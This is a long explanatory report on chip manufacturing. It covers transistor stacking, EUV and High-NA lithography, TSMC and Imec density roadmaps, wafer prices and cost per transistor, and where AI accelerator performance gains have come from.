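At the IEDM conference in December 2023, Intel, TSMC and Samsung showed working prototypes of stacked transistors (CFETs), with gate pitches of 60 nanometres for Intel, 48 for TSMC, and 48 and 45 for Samsung. TSMC later built a ring oscillator, a loop of switches used to measure speed, from about a thousand CFETs. In June 2026 IBM presented what it calls a 0.7-nanometre technology, made by joining two wafers with a very thin insulator. *IBM goes sub-1nm, develops 0.7nm-class technology* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the technology offers up to 50% more performance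 or up to 70% better energy efficiency than IBM's 2-nanometre process. IBM says production could begin within five years at the earliest.

Imec's results give an idea of how far this design is from mass production. The lower transistors in its earlier test devices had a very high contact resistance of 1,753 ohm-micrometres. In 2026 Imec added an insulating layer under the source and drain early in the process, which kept these regions from growing into the silicon below and left more room for metal. The resistance fell to 378 ohm-micrometres, the current rose fivefold, and the share of lower transistors that worked increased from 45% to 85%. That share is still far too low for an AI chip, which has tens of billions of transistors, among which manufacturers can tolerate only a handful of defects.

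Huawei already sells a coarser kind of stack, which folds blocks of logic made from ordinary transistors over one another. This raised the density of its Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip by 53.5%, to 238 million transistors per square millimetre.

### EUV, High-NA and Hyper-NA

Denser cells also need finer wires, and the printing machines limit how fine these can be. In lithography, light passes over a mask that carries the pattern and projects a reduced image of it onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The narrowest line that a machine can print in a regular pattern is

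line width = k × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k depends on the coating, the illumination and the pattern. It cannot be smaller than 0.25, and in current machines it is about 0.32. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb it, so EUV machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines.

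With the wavelength fixed, a higher NA is the main way to print finer lines. The pitch in the table is one line plus one gap of equal width. The values for Hyper-NA, which ASML has not built yet, assume the same k.

| Type of EUV | NA | Narrowest line | Finest pitch in one exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.33 | 13 nm | 26 nm |
| High-NA | 0.55 | 8 nm | 16 nm |
| Hyper-NA | 0.75 | about 6 nm | about 12 nm |

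The 22-nanometre wires that Imec gives for N2 are too fine for one standard exposure. A factory can still print them by splitting the pattern between two masks and exposing the wafer twice, with the second set of lines between those of the first. This takes more steps, and any error in aligning the two exposures shifts the wires. High-NA can print the same pattern in one exposure. TrendForce's *imec Achieves Single-Patterning High-NA EUV Milestones* (2025) describes a demonstration at a pitch of 20 nanometres. For the A3 generation, Imec plans wires 12 to 16 nanometres apart, which would require Hyper-NA or two exposures with High-NA.

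The wider optics of High-NA machines reduce the depth over which the image stays sharp. This depth falls with the square of the NA, so it is 2.8 times shallower with High-NA, and the wafer has to be flatter and the coating thinner. High-NA machines also shrink the mask's pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other, where earlier machines shrink it fourfold in both. A mask of the usual size therefore covers half the area, a little over 400 square millimetres. Phone chips fit easily, but the largest AI chips are about twice that size, so their makers would have to join two exposures precisely or divide the chip into smaller ones.

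Intel received the first High-NA machine in December 2023 for research, and a commercial model passed its acceptance tests at Intel's site in Oregon two years later. Intel plans to use High-NA for its 14A process in 2027 or 2028. TSMC has no plans to use it in any process through 2029. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, said in April 2026 that the company's engineers keep finding ways to shrink circuits without the machines. He called them "very, very expensive" but said TSMC might need them one day.

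TSMC and Intel have different reasons to take a risk on High-NA EUV. TSMC already makes large volumes of chips with standard EUV and knows how to align double exposures, so a new machine has to save enough steps to justify its price. Intel tried to avoid EUV in the 2010s by using multiple exposures with older light sources for its 10-nanometre generation, and it fell years behind. Early experience with High-NA might help it catch up. TSMC seems to lose little density by not using High-NA for its next generation. Imec assumes High-NA for A14 and calculates cells 1.22 times as dense as those of N2, while TSMC promises a factor of 1.23 for its A14 without High-NA.

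### What TSMC has promised until 2029

TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, so its own figures are the best guide to the next few years.

| Process | Compared with | Density | Speed at same power | Power at same speed | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | N3E | 1.15× (logic up to 1.2×) | +10 to 15% | −25 to 30% | late 2025 |
| A16 | N2P | 1.07 to 1.10× | +8 to 10% | −15 to 20% | 2027 |
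| A14 | N2 | 1.2× (logic 1.23×) | +10 to 15% | −25 to 30% | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | logic 1.06× | not published | not published | 2029 |
| A12 | A16 | not published | higher | lower | 2029 |

The density figures outside the brackets, except for A13, refer to a typical chip, which TSMC defines as 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits. SRAM and analogue circuits shrink less than logic, so the density of the whole chip increases less than the density of its logic.

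*TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* (Chen, 2026) reports that A14 is on schedule, with trial production planned for 2027. *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in November 2026 TSMC released a nearly final design kit, the set of rules and models that customers need to lay out a chip. TSMC (2026) describes A13 as a direct shrink of A14, so customers can reuse their A14 designs with few changes. All lengths become about 3% shorter, which saves 6% of the area, less than earlier shrinks of this kind saved.

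The time it takes density to double follows from the gain and the years it took:

doubling time = years × ln 2 / ln(gain)

Density rises by a factor of 1.2 in the three years from N2 in late 2025 to A14 in late 2028. At that rate, it would double every 3 × 0.693 / 0.182 = 11.4 years, or every ten years using the logic figure of 1.23. The processes for AI chips improve at a similar pace. If A12 gains as much over A16 as A14 does over N2, as Tom's Hardware expects, a typical A12 chip in 2029 will be about 1.3 times as dense as one made in N2P.

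Progress was faster a few years ago. TSMC says N3E has 1.6 times the logic density of N5, introduced in 2020. With further gains of 1.2 times for N2 and 1.23 times for A14, the total increase from 2020 to 2028 is a factor of 2.4, or a doubling every six and a half years. Moore's law would have produced a factor of 16. Measured in doublings, N3E alone accounts for more than half of the 2.4-fold gain, and N3E and N2 together account for about three quarters.

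Higher density also makes cooling harder if designers use the more efficient transistors to gain speed. An A14 chip would have 1.2 times as many transistors per area as an N2 chip, and each would use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, so the chip would give off 10 to 16% less heat per area. If designers instead ran it 10 to 15% faster, each transistor would use as much power as in N2, and the chip would give off 20% more heat per area.

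### Imec's roadmap to 2038

Imec plans further ahead than any manufacturer. It develops new processes with TSMC, Intel, Samsung, ASML and others, and its roadmap shows what they are working towards. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives the dimensions of a typical cell for each generation. A generation's density relative to N2 is N2's gate pitch times its cell height, divided by the same product for that generation.

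| Generation | Year | Tracks | CPP × cell height | Area | Density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 6 | 48 × 132 nm | 6,336 nm² | 1.00 |
| A14 | 2028 | 5.5 | 45 × 115 nm | 5,175 nm² | 1.22 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 5.5 | 42 × 98 nm | 4,116 nm² | 1.54 |
| A7 | 2033 | 4.5 | 42 × 80 nm | 3,360 nm² | 1.89 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 4 | 42 × 64 nm | 2,688 nm² | 2.36 |
| A3 | 2038 | 3 | 39 × 50 nm | 1,950 nm² | 3.25 |

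Density would grow 3.25-fold in 12 or 13 years, doubling every seven to eight years. At the pace of Moore's law, it would grow at least 64-fold in the same time.

The total is the product of a factor of 1.23 from closer gates, 1.32 from closer wires and 2 from halving the number of tracks. The first two come from finer printing and together give a factor of only 1.6. The factor of 2 depends on new cell designs, which cannot repeat the gain many times because a cell with three tracks has little left to remove. A3's gate pitch of 39 nanometres is also close to the practical minimum of 36 to 38. For A2, the generation after A3, Imec plans channels a few atoms thick.

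The pace also depends on a new generation arriving every 2.4 years, for five steps in 12 years. Tom's Hardware notes that manufacturers now typically take three years, with small improvements in between. The steps are no larger than TSMC's, at 1.22 to 1.38 times the density. If each took three years, A3 would arrive in 2041, and density would double only about every nine years.

CPP times cell height is only a rough measure of density, even if every dimension turns out as planned. Cells all have the same height, but their widths range from two or three gate pitches for a simple switch to twenty or more for a circuit that stores a bit between steps. A new design can make every cell shorter but some cells wider. CFET cells are a likely example, since they need space for connections between the two levels. The measure also leaves out the silicon that designers have to leave empty where wiring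 is crowded, and it doesn't cover SRAM, which fills a large part of many chips and has almost stopped shrinking.

Imec's dimensions are research targets, and the dimensions in products can be larger. For example, Intel's 18A belongs to the N2 generation, but its most compact cells are 26% larger than Imec's value for N2 by the same measure.

### How past roadmaps fared

The industry's 2015 international roadmap forecast that transistors would stop shrinking in 2021, because further shrinking would no longer be economical, and that manufacturers would then stack them to increase density. It was roughly right about gates, whose pitch has hardly changed since TSMC's first "3 nm" process. But density kept rising because manufacturers found ways to shorten cells without stacking transistors. Stacked transistors have also taken longer to develop than the roadmap forecast, and in 2026 nobody mass-produces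 logic with them.

Imec's mistakes have been in the other direction. In its 2022 roadmap, which Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* describes, generations followed one another every two years. Later versions moved the dates back:

| Version of the roadmap | A7 | A3 | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2030 | 2034 | 2036 |
| May 2026 | 2033 | 2038 | 2041 |
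| Mujtaba's version | 2034 | 2040 | 2043 |

Between the 2022 and 2026 versions of the roadmap, the expected date for the A3 generation slipped four years, from 2034 to 2038, and the date for A2 slipped five. Versions from the years between fit this trend. PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10 nm silicon won't arrive until* lists A2 for 2039, and the SemiWiki post lists A7 for 2031.

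Imec's new chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, presented the May 2026 dates on a slide that month, and the table of cell dimensions above uses them. Mujtaba took the later dates from a Chinese report and writes that they mark the end of development, in which case production would start later still. The two sets of dates may therefore come from different Imec presentations with different definitions, but neither has A3 in production before 2038.

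The expected introduction of CFETs has slipped too. In May, Imec presented them as the leading candidate for A7 in 2033, and in a September article it still called A7 their most likely starting point. In November, Vandenameele said that commercial CFETs would have to wait for the 0.5-nanometre generation in 2036, according to 凤凰网's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026), a Chinese news report. That generation is A5, whose date has not changed. Manufacturers would have to make A7's 80-nanometre cells with nanosheets, which Imec already considered possible but difficult. The delay would not necessarily reduce density in 2033, but it leaves manufacturers only one generation of experience with CFETs before A3, which relies on them for its three-track cells.

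### Continuing, but several times slower

PC Gamer concluded from an earlier Imec roadmap that Moore's law is "alive and kicking". Tom's Hardware drew a similar conclusion from Imec's 2026 roadmap, because cells keep shrinking even though the distance between gates stays the same. They are right that density is still rising. Every generation TSMC and Imec have announced fits more logic into the same area, and Imec has a plausible design for each step until at least 2038.

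The pace has nevertheless slowed so much that calling the trend Moore's law is misleading. Doubling density every seven to eleven years is 3.5 to 5.5 times slower than doubling it every two. Imec itself once forecast that density would roughly follow Moore's law for another eight to ten years, but TSMC's figures since 2020 fall far short of that.

Logic would become about four times as dense between 2026 and 2040 at Imec's planned pace, and about 2.3 times as dense at TSMC's. It would become three times as dense if each generation brought the gains that Imec plans but a new one arrived only every three years. The 2.3-fold increase requires only that manufacturers keep improving at the slow pace TSMC expects until 2028. The fourfold increase requires chips with billions of working CFETs, wires less than 20 nanometres apart and no further delays to the roadmap.

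## Why newer transistors are no longer cheaper

Higher density makes a transistor cheaper only if density grows faster than the cost of a wafer. For decades, each new generation doubled the number of transistors on a wafer while making the wafer perhaps 40% more expensive, so each transistor cost about 30% less. TSMC's density now grows by 15 to 20% per generation, and the reported price of a wafer has risen by 50% in a single step.

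### The cost of a working transistor

The cost depends on three quantities:

cost per working transistor = wafer cost / (transistors per wafer × yield)

A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Holt, who ran manufacturing at Intel, expresses the cost of a transistor as cost per area times area per transistor in *Moore's Law: A Path Going Forward* (2016). Holt notes that cost per area has risen with every generation and that this rise has recently accelerated, so density has to grow faster to compensate.

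Yield falls sharply as chips get larger. If defects are scattered at random, the share of chips without any is exp(−A × D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit area. With one defect per 10 square centimetres, 90% of chips of 1 square centimetre work, but only 45% of chips of 8 square centimetres, the size of a large AI chip. A working transistor on the large chip therefore costs twice as much, even though it comes from the same wafer. Manufacturers reduce this difference by switching off the faulty parts of many damaged AI chips so that the rest can be used.

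New processes start with more defects than mature ones, so a transistor is most expensive in the first years of a generation.

### What makes a wafer more expensive

Every additional mask adds a round of coating, exposing, developing and etching to wafer production. *Economics in the 3D Era* (Jones, 2020) attributes the growing number of masks to additional layers of wiring and more complex transistors. Splitting a fine pattern between two masks repeats the whole sequence, which is why the last generations before EUV became so expensive. EUV removed many of the repeated exposures, but the machines cost far more. *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* (Tom's Hardware) puts the price of a standard EUV machine at about $200 million, and *Transistor Prices Stagnate* (Appuals) puts High-NA machines at $300 million to $400 million.

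Manufacturers used to save money by reusing old machines for the next process. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that they reused 60 to 70% of their equipment at the last major transition, and that this share is now falling sharply because nanosheets and backside power need different machines.

Development also takes longer. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, build the factories and reach high volume. If investment has to return 10% a year, a dollar spent six years before the first sales has to bring back $1.77.

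TSMC does not publish its prices, but journalists and analysts collect them from customers and suppliers. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* lists $2,000 for a 90 nm wafer in 2004 and $3,000 for a 28 nm wafer in 2014, a 50% increase in ten years. Over roughly the next decade, the price rose tenfold, to about $30,000 for an N2 wafer.

### The claim that costs stopped falling at 28 nm

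According to *Is the cost reduction associated with IC scaling over?* (Or-Bach, 2012), Nvidia complained as early as 2012 that TSMC's coming 20 nm process was "essentially worthless". Or-Bach (2014) argued that Moore's law had ended at 28 nm. Manufacturers could still double the number of transistors on a chip, but no longer at a lower cost per transistor.

Or-Bach combined published charts instead of building a cost model. The charts came from GlobalFoundries (lithography costs), Nvidia (wafer prices) and the consultancy IBS (cost per logic gate). They suggested that higher wafer prices would cancel out most of the gain in density after 28 nm.

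His other argument concerned the rest of the chip. Two generations after 28 nm, logic could in theory be four times as dense, but fast SRAM only 1.1 times. On an average chip, SRAM took up 65% of the area, and input, output and analogue circuits took up at least another 10%. If those circuits do not shrink at all and logic fills the remaining 25%, the same chip needs

0.65/1.1 + 0.10 + 0.25/4 ≈ 0.75

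of its former area. A wafer that cost twice as much would then halve the cost of a logic gate but make the whole chip 50% more expensive.

Or-Bach had a commercial interest in the conclusion because he runs MonolithIC 3D, which promotes stacking transistors made with older processes instead of shrinking them. But others in the industry agreed. *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm* (Or-Bach, 2016) cites a Samsung slide that put the lowest cost per transistor at 28 nm. Eben Upton, who leads the company behind the cheap Raspberry Pi computers, told Tom's Hardware the same in 2019 and expected it to remain true for the foreseeable future.

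The best-known confirmation came from Milind Shah of Google in a course at the IEDM conference in 2023. His chart shows the cost of 100 million gates in each generation relative to the cost at 28 nm, not in dollars. Semiconductor Digest quotes his conclusion that the old reduction to 0.7 times the cost "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* points out that the gates cost slightly more at 5 nm and 3 nm than at 28 nm. Neither Semiconductor Digest nor Tom's Hardware reports what wafer prices, yields or circuits Shah assumed.

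### Estimates in which costs kept falling

Intel published the opposite result. Holt's chart shows cost per transistor falling along its historical trend because Intel's transistor density was growing faster than usual. *Intel -- The Litmus Test* (Or-Bach, 2015) describes a 2015 keynote in which an Intel researcher showed the decline accelerating at 14 and 10 nm. However, the 10 nm value was a forecast, and Intel's 10 nm process arrived years late.

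Scotten Jones's firm, IC Knowledge, modelled chip costs but did not make chips. In a talk that SemiWiki published around 2017, he calculated what each process would cost in a new Taiwanese factory producing 40,000 wafers a month. The cost per transistor stopped falling between 20 and 16 nm, because TSMC introduced FinFETs without shrinking the circuits, and then resumed its usual decline. His cost curve matched Intel's down to 7 nm.

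Apple's phone chips are a check on these models, because they are real products of roughly constant size. TechSpot reports prices that Bajarin gathered from Apple's supply chain:

| | A7 (2013) | A18 Pro (2024) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 28 nm | 3 nm | |
| Price per wafer | $5,000 | $18,000 | × 3.6 |
| Price per mm² | $0.07 | $0.25 | × 3.6 |
| Transistors | 1 billion | 20 billion | × 20 |

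The price per transistor fell by 82%, halving about every four and a half years. If a 28 nm wafer cost only $3,000, the figure HWCooling gives, the price per transistor still fell by 70%. Most of the gain came early. Between the A16 and the A18 Pro, density rose by less than 10% per generation.

### Why the estimates disagree

Going from 28 nm to 3 nm took six generations (20, 16, 10, 7, 5 and 3 nm). If each had cut the cost per transistor by 30%, a 3 nm transistor would cost 12% as much as a 28 nm one. Apple's figures give 18 to 30%, while Shah's give slightly more than 100%.

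Part of the disagreement comes from what each analyst counts. Jones's 2020 model leaves out yield, masks and design. Masks alone add a lot to the cost of products made in small numbers. He put a set of masks at $1.2 million for 28 nm and $10.5 million for 7 nm. If a set is used for only 100 wafers instead of 100,000, each wafer costs 18 times as much at 7 nm and five times as much at 28 nm. The low transistor costs in Jones's model therefore apply only to companies that sell millions of chips.

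The same ratios reveal what the model assumes for the wafers themselves. If W is the cost of a 7 nm wafer without masks, then

(W + $105,000) / (W + $105) = 18.05

which gives a W of about $6,000. The equivalent calculation for 28 nm gives about $3,000. HWCooling lists a price of $10,000 for a 7 nm wafer, so a customer paid far more than Jones's production cost. An analyst who uses prices and one who uses costs can reach different conclusions about the same process.

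The comparison also depends on the starting price. Reported prices for a 28 nm wafer range from $3,000 to $5,000, and in a series normalised to 28 nm, choosing the lower price makes every later generation look 67% more expensive than the higher price would. The age of the factory has a similar effect. Jones compares only new factories, but a customer choosing between processes in 2016 could buy 28 nm wafers from a factory whose machines had been partly paid off. TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) models production cost and price separately for this reason, and accounts for each factory's age.

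Finally, a gate is cheaper than the average circuit. In 2024 SemiWiki published measurements of ten chips made with 7 nm and 5 nm processes, in which logic filled slightly less than half the area and memory slightly less than a third. Or-Bach assumed much more memory. With the measured shares, doubling the wafer price, as in his example, would make the whole chip about 20% more expensive instead of 50%.

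The evidence from Apple makes it hard to believe that transistor costs stopped falling completely at 28 nm for large, high-volume chips. Or-Bach was probably right about small production runs and chips full of memory and analogue circuits. The dispute mostly concerns the past, because the same SemiWiki article, based on TechInsights' cost model, forecasts a "modest" overall reduction by 2034. It forecasts that transistor costs will rise at TSMC's 2 nm generation, fall at the next and rise again with the first CFETs.

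### From N3 to N2 and A16

HWCooling, citing the Taiwanese newspaper China Times, gives $18,000 to $20,000 for an N3 wafer and about $30,000 for N2. A typical chip has 1.15 times as many transistors per area in N2, so at equal yield the price per transistor changes by

($30,000 / $20,000) / 1.15 ≈ 1.30

or an increase of 30%. Starting from $18,000, the increase would be 45%. To keep the price per transistor constant, an N2 wafer could cost no more than $23,000. N2 is also 10 to 15% faster at the same power, and after an adjustment for speed the increase from $20,000 shrinks to between 13 and 19%.

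The reported prices give a longer series if one assumes a chip made only of logic, which is the most favourable case. The density gains for 7 nm and 5 nm come from Jones's 2020 figures, and those for later nodes come from TSMC.

| Step | Wafer price | Logic density | Price per logic transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nm to 7 nm | × 1.67 | × 1.85 | −10% |
| 7 nm to 5 nm | × 1.60 | × 1.82 | −12% |
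| 5 nm to N3E | × 1.13 to 1.25 | × 1.6 | −22 to −30% |
| N3E to N2 | × 1.5 to 1.67 | × 1.2 | +25 to +39% |
| N2 to A16 | up to × 1.5 | × 1.07 to 1.10 | up to +36 to +40% |

The last row uses the $45,000 that TSMC was reportedly considering charging for an A16 wafer, and TSMC's density figure for a typical chip. At that price, a logic transistor in A16 would cost slightly more than one in the 10 nm process of 2016, ten years earlier, without adjusting for inflation. The newer transistor does use much less energy.

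Bajarin's model gives a similar result for large AI chips. A billion transistors cost about $5.40 in N5 and about $11 in A16, though the A16 figure could plausibly be anywhere from the high single digits to the low teens. The N5 figure fits the reported wafer price of $16,000. A wafer holds about 63 chips the size of Nvidia's H100, each with 80 billion transistors, so a billion transistors would cost $3.20 if every chip worked and $5.40 if about 60% did. Bajarin is more confident of the direction than of the exact amounts because he had to piece the inputs together from many sources.

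### What TSMC charges and what it spends

Customers pay TSMC's price, which includes its profit. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs, which include depreciation of the machines but not research.

| Period | Gross margin | Production cost per dollar of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 (forecast) | 51.5 to 53.5% | about $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 59.5% | $0.41 |
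| Second quarter of 2026 | 67.7% | $0.32 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 66.4% | $0.34 |

The early values come from TSMC (2023) and TSMC (2025), and the latest from 张's Chinese report on TSMC's results, *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. If production costs per wafer had not changed, the rise since late 2023 would correspond to a price increase of about 40%. Fuller factories explain some of the rise, because they spread fixed costs over more wafers. But a large part of what customers now pay for advanced chips is profit, which competition could reduce without any technical progress.

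This is less true of the newest process, N2. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the small fall in the third quarter to shipments of 2 nm chips. TSMC had forecast that N2 would lower its overall margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of the year, and N2 brought in 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter. N2's margin would have to be only about 20 to 32% for so small a share to have that effect. A $30,000 wafer would then cost TSMC between $20,000 and $24,000 to make.

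That cost should fall as the factories fill up. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs $28 billion to $30 billion for N2 and A16, compared with $16 billion for N5. Over five years of full production, or three million wafers, that is $9,300 to $10,000 per wafer for the newer processes and $5,300 for N5. More expensive factories therefore account for $4,000 to $4,700 of the $14,000 difference between the reported prices of N5 and N2 wafers. The rest must come from materials, additional processing, low early output and profit.

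TSMC plans to raise prices further. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports an increase of 5 to 10% on advanced processes for 2027, plus a premium of 10 to 15% for customers who want more high-performance chips than they first ordered. The reasons given for the increase, according to *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다* (박, 2026), are higher prices for materials and machines, and the cost of factories in the United States, Japan and Germany. In October, *再涨价！消息称台积电先进晶圆价格2027Q1拟计划再上调6%~8%* (金融界, 2026) reported a further rise of 6 to 8% for the most advanced wafers. Some customers may also have to pay in advance, according to *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (TechSpot, 2026).

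Wei told analysts in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but that customers could not survive the increase.

### Factories, designs and the remaining manufacturers

A leading-edge factory costs $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Labour and construction costs differ between countries, but the machines cost much the same everywhere. An early plan for TSMC's Arizona site would have cost $40 billion for 50,000 wafers a month on its N5 and N3 processes, according to SemiAnalysis. By July 2026, TSMC had committed $265 billion to Arizona and was planning 13 more factories in Taiwan, some for packaging.

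Designing a chip has also become more expensive. HWCooling cites an estimate of up to $725 million to develop a 2 nm chip and prepare it for production. For a phone chip that sells 100 million units, that is about $7 each. A start-up that sells 10,000 chips would have to recover $72,500 on each one. Estimates of this size usually include software and circuit blocks that a company can reuse, so the next design costs less. TechInsights' *Design Costs too high?* questions whether design costs are reducing the number of advanced chip designs, since the number completed for the three newest processes grew in 2022. High costs seem to affect which companies can afford to design an advanced chip more than whether any company does.

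Few manufacturers can afford to keep up. Jones's 2017 comparison covered processes from 12 companies between 130 and 7 nm, but his 2020 roadmap for advanced logic listed only Intel, Samsung and TSMC, which are still the only three in 2026. EEJournal (2018) quotes a forecast from the McClean Report, an industry survey, that "probably" only three contract manufacturers would offer high-volume leading-edge production over the following five years.

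This concentration helps explain TSMC's margins. Customers cannot easily move a finished design to another manufacturer, because each process has its own transistors, cells and design rules. Wei said a new partnership takes about five years to reach high volume. Rising prices and scarce capacity still give customers a reason to try. 金融界 reports that companies such as Qualcomm and AMD are looking for alternatives, and that Samsung is trying to raise the yield of its second 2 nm process above 70%. If Samsung succeeds, transistor prices could fall, or rise more slowly, without further shrinking.

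### Whether AI can pay for new processes

Phone makers used to provide much of the demand for each new process. Their chips sell in huge numbers and are small, so many of them work even when defects are still common. But phone makers are sensitive to price. A wafer holds about 640 chips of 100 square millimetres, so the extra $10,000 for an N2 wafer adds about $17 to each working phone chip if the yield is 90%. At a yield of 60%, it adds about $265 to each working large AI chip, which is a tiny share of the price of an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

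AI companies also gain more from the improvements that new processes still bring, such as lower energy use. A data centre with a fixed power supply can run more chips if each uses less energy. Bajarin argues that these buyers now judge chips by computation per watt and by the revenue a group of chips can earn, rather than by cost per transistor. He thinks the industry would have had to slow down drastically without AI. *The end of Moore's Law?*, an earlier essay by Kressel published by the OECD, argued that the most advanced chips made sense only for products that sell in high volumes or need the highest performance. AI accelerators increasingly meet both conditions.

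TSMC now earns most of its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators but also ordinary processors. In the third quarter of 2026, this category brought in 68% of TSMC's $46.7 billion revenue. Smartphones brought in 21%, or about $39 billion at an annual rate. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, so its smartphone revenue would not cover the investment even before production costs.

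Phone-chip designers are still adopting the newest processes. Apple, MediaTek and Qualcomm are moving to N2, and Wei reported strong interest in A14 from phone and AI customers. The exception is A16, which TSMC intends for data-centre chips.

A fall in AI spending could slow the development of new processes, because they now depend on AI demand. Bajarin expects demand for AI processors to stay strong into 2027 or 2028. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but is not sure it will hold without a dip. Because a new process takes five to seven years, TSMC has to start paying for the generations of the early 2030s before it knows whether that demand will last. 张 reports that TSMC is building or equipping about 20 factories at once, compared with the four or five that used to be normal. If AI companies cut their orders, TSMC would still have to pay for those factories, and phone makers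 could not replace the lost orders at today's prices.

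## Where the performance gains of AI chips have come from

Logic transistors have hardly become cheaper in recent process generations, but a dollar spent on AI chips still buys more computation every year. This is possible because transistors account for very little of a chip's price. At the $5.40 per billion transistors that Bajarin estimates for N5, the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 cost about $430, while the chip sold for about $26,000 in 2025.

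The rest of the price covers memory, packaging, development and profit. Computation per dollar therefore depends mostly on how much arithmetic designers get from each transistor and on what sellers charge for the finished accelerator.

### Price-performance since 2023

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. The estimate covers 24 chip models. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total performance of the chips sold by the total spent on them, so chips with higher sales count for more.

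The growth was very uneven. Until mid-2024, when most of the money went to the H100 and its variants, price-performance rose by only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which includes the GB200 and the GB300. By the end of 2025, these two chips made up almost four fifths of spending:

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Share of spending, late 2025 |
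|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 1% |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 26% |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 3% |
| Others | 2.42 | 15% |

Amazon's and Google's chips look much cheaper partly because Epoch AI prices them differently. The two companies design these chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses roughly what they pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its profit. A customer who rents a TPU also pays Google's margin, so gets less for each dollar than the table suggests.

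Epoch AI measures performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed and leaves its score unchanged, so the measure excludes that gain. The GB300 is an exception because it is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. Epoch AI appears to have used the 4-bit speed, since its price and performance ratios for the chip fit only that speed. At its 8-bit speed, the GB300 would score about 1.55, less than the older GB200, and the average for late 2025 would be about 18% lower.

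The measure understates the gain for a buyer who can switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. The GB300 performs 4.7 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar as the H100 performs 8-bit operations.

Progress was slower over a longer period. Epoch AI studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew by about 33% a year. It doubled every 2.07 years for processors that AI researchers commonly used and every 2.95 years for those with the best price-performance at each date. These figures also exclude gains from shorter number formats, since they cover only 32-bit arithmetic.

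The recent estimate does not prove that progress has accelerated. Its range of doubling times, 1.4 to 2.3 years, slightly overlaps the older study's range of 2.24 to 2.72 years, and the three years it covers include only one major change of chip generation. In November 2026, Epoch AI itself still described the trend since the early 2010s as a doubling about every 2.5 years.

### A thousandfold gain in ten years

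Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has broken down the growth in AI chips' speed by cause. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compared the K20X of 2012, which performed about 4 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which performs up to 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to Blackwell, at 20,000 trillion.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to Blackwell |
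|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | × 16 | × 32 |
| More complex instructions | × 12.5 | × 12.5 |
| Better process | × 2.5 | × 3 |
| Sparsity | × 2 | × 2 |
| Two logic chips instead of one | | × 2 |
| Total | × 1,000 | × 4,800 |

Newer manufacturing processes contributed about an eighth of the doublings in performance. But Dally measured their contribution by performance per watt, which leaves out the extra transistors that a newer process fits onto a chip. Designers needed those transistors for the larger arithmetic units that produced the other gains.

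The other factors are approximate too. Dally puts the energy efficiency gain at 1,250-fold, so the remaining factor of four in speed came from higher power. But the factors for number formats, instructions, manufacturing process and sparsity multiply to 2,400, almost twice the efficiency gain they should explain.

Complex instructions improve performance by spreading a fixed energy overhead over more arithmetic. Before a processor can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. On a GPU this takes about 30 picojoules in a 45-nanometre process, however much arithmetic the instruction triggers. Nvidia's K20X performed one multiplication and one addition per instruction. Nvidia later added an instruction for four of each, and in 2017 it introduced matrix-multiply units called tensor cores. A single tensor core instruction multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices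 and adds the result to a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

| Instruction | Energy for arithmetic | Share of energy lost to overhead |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 1.5 pJ | 95% |
| Four multiplications and additions | 6 pJ | 83% |
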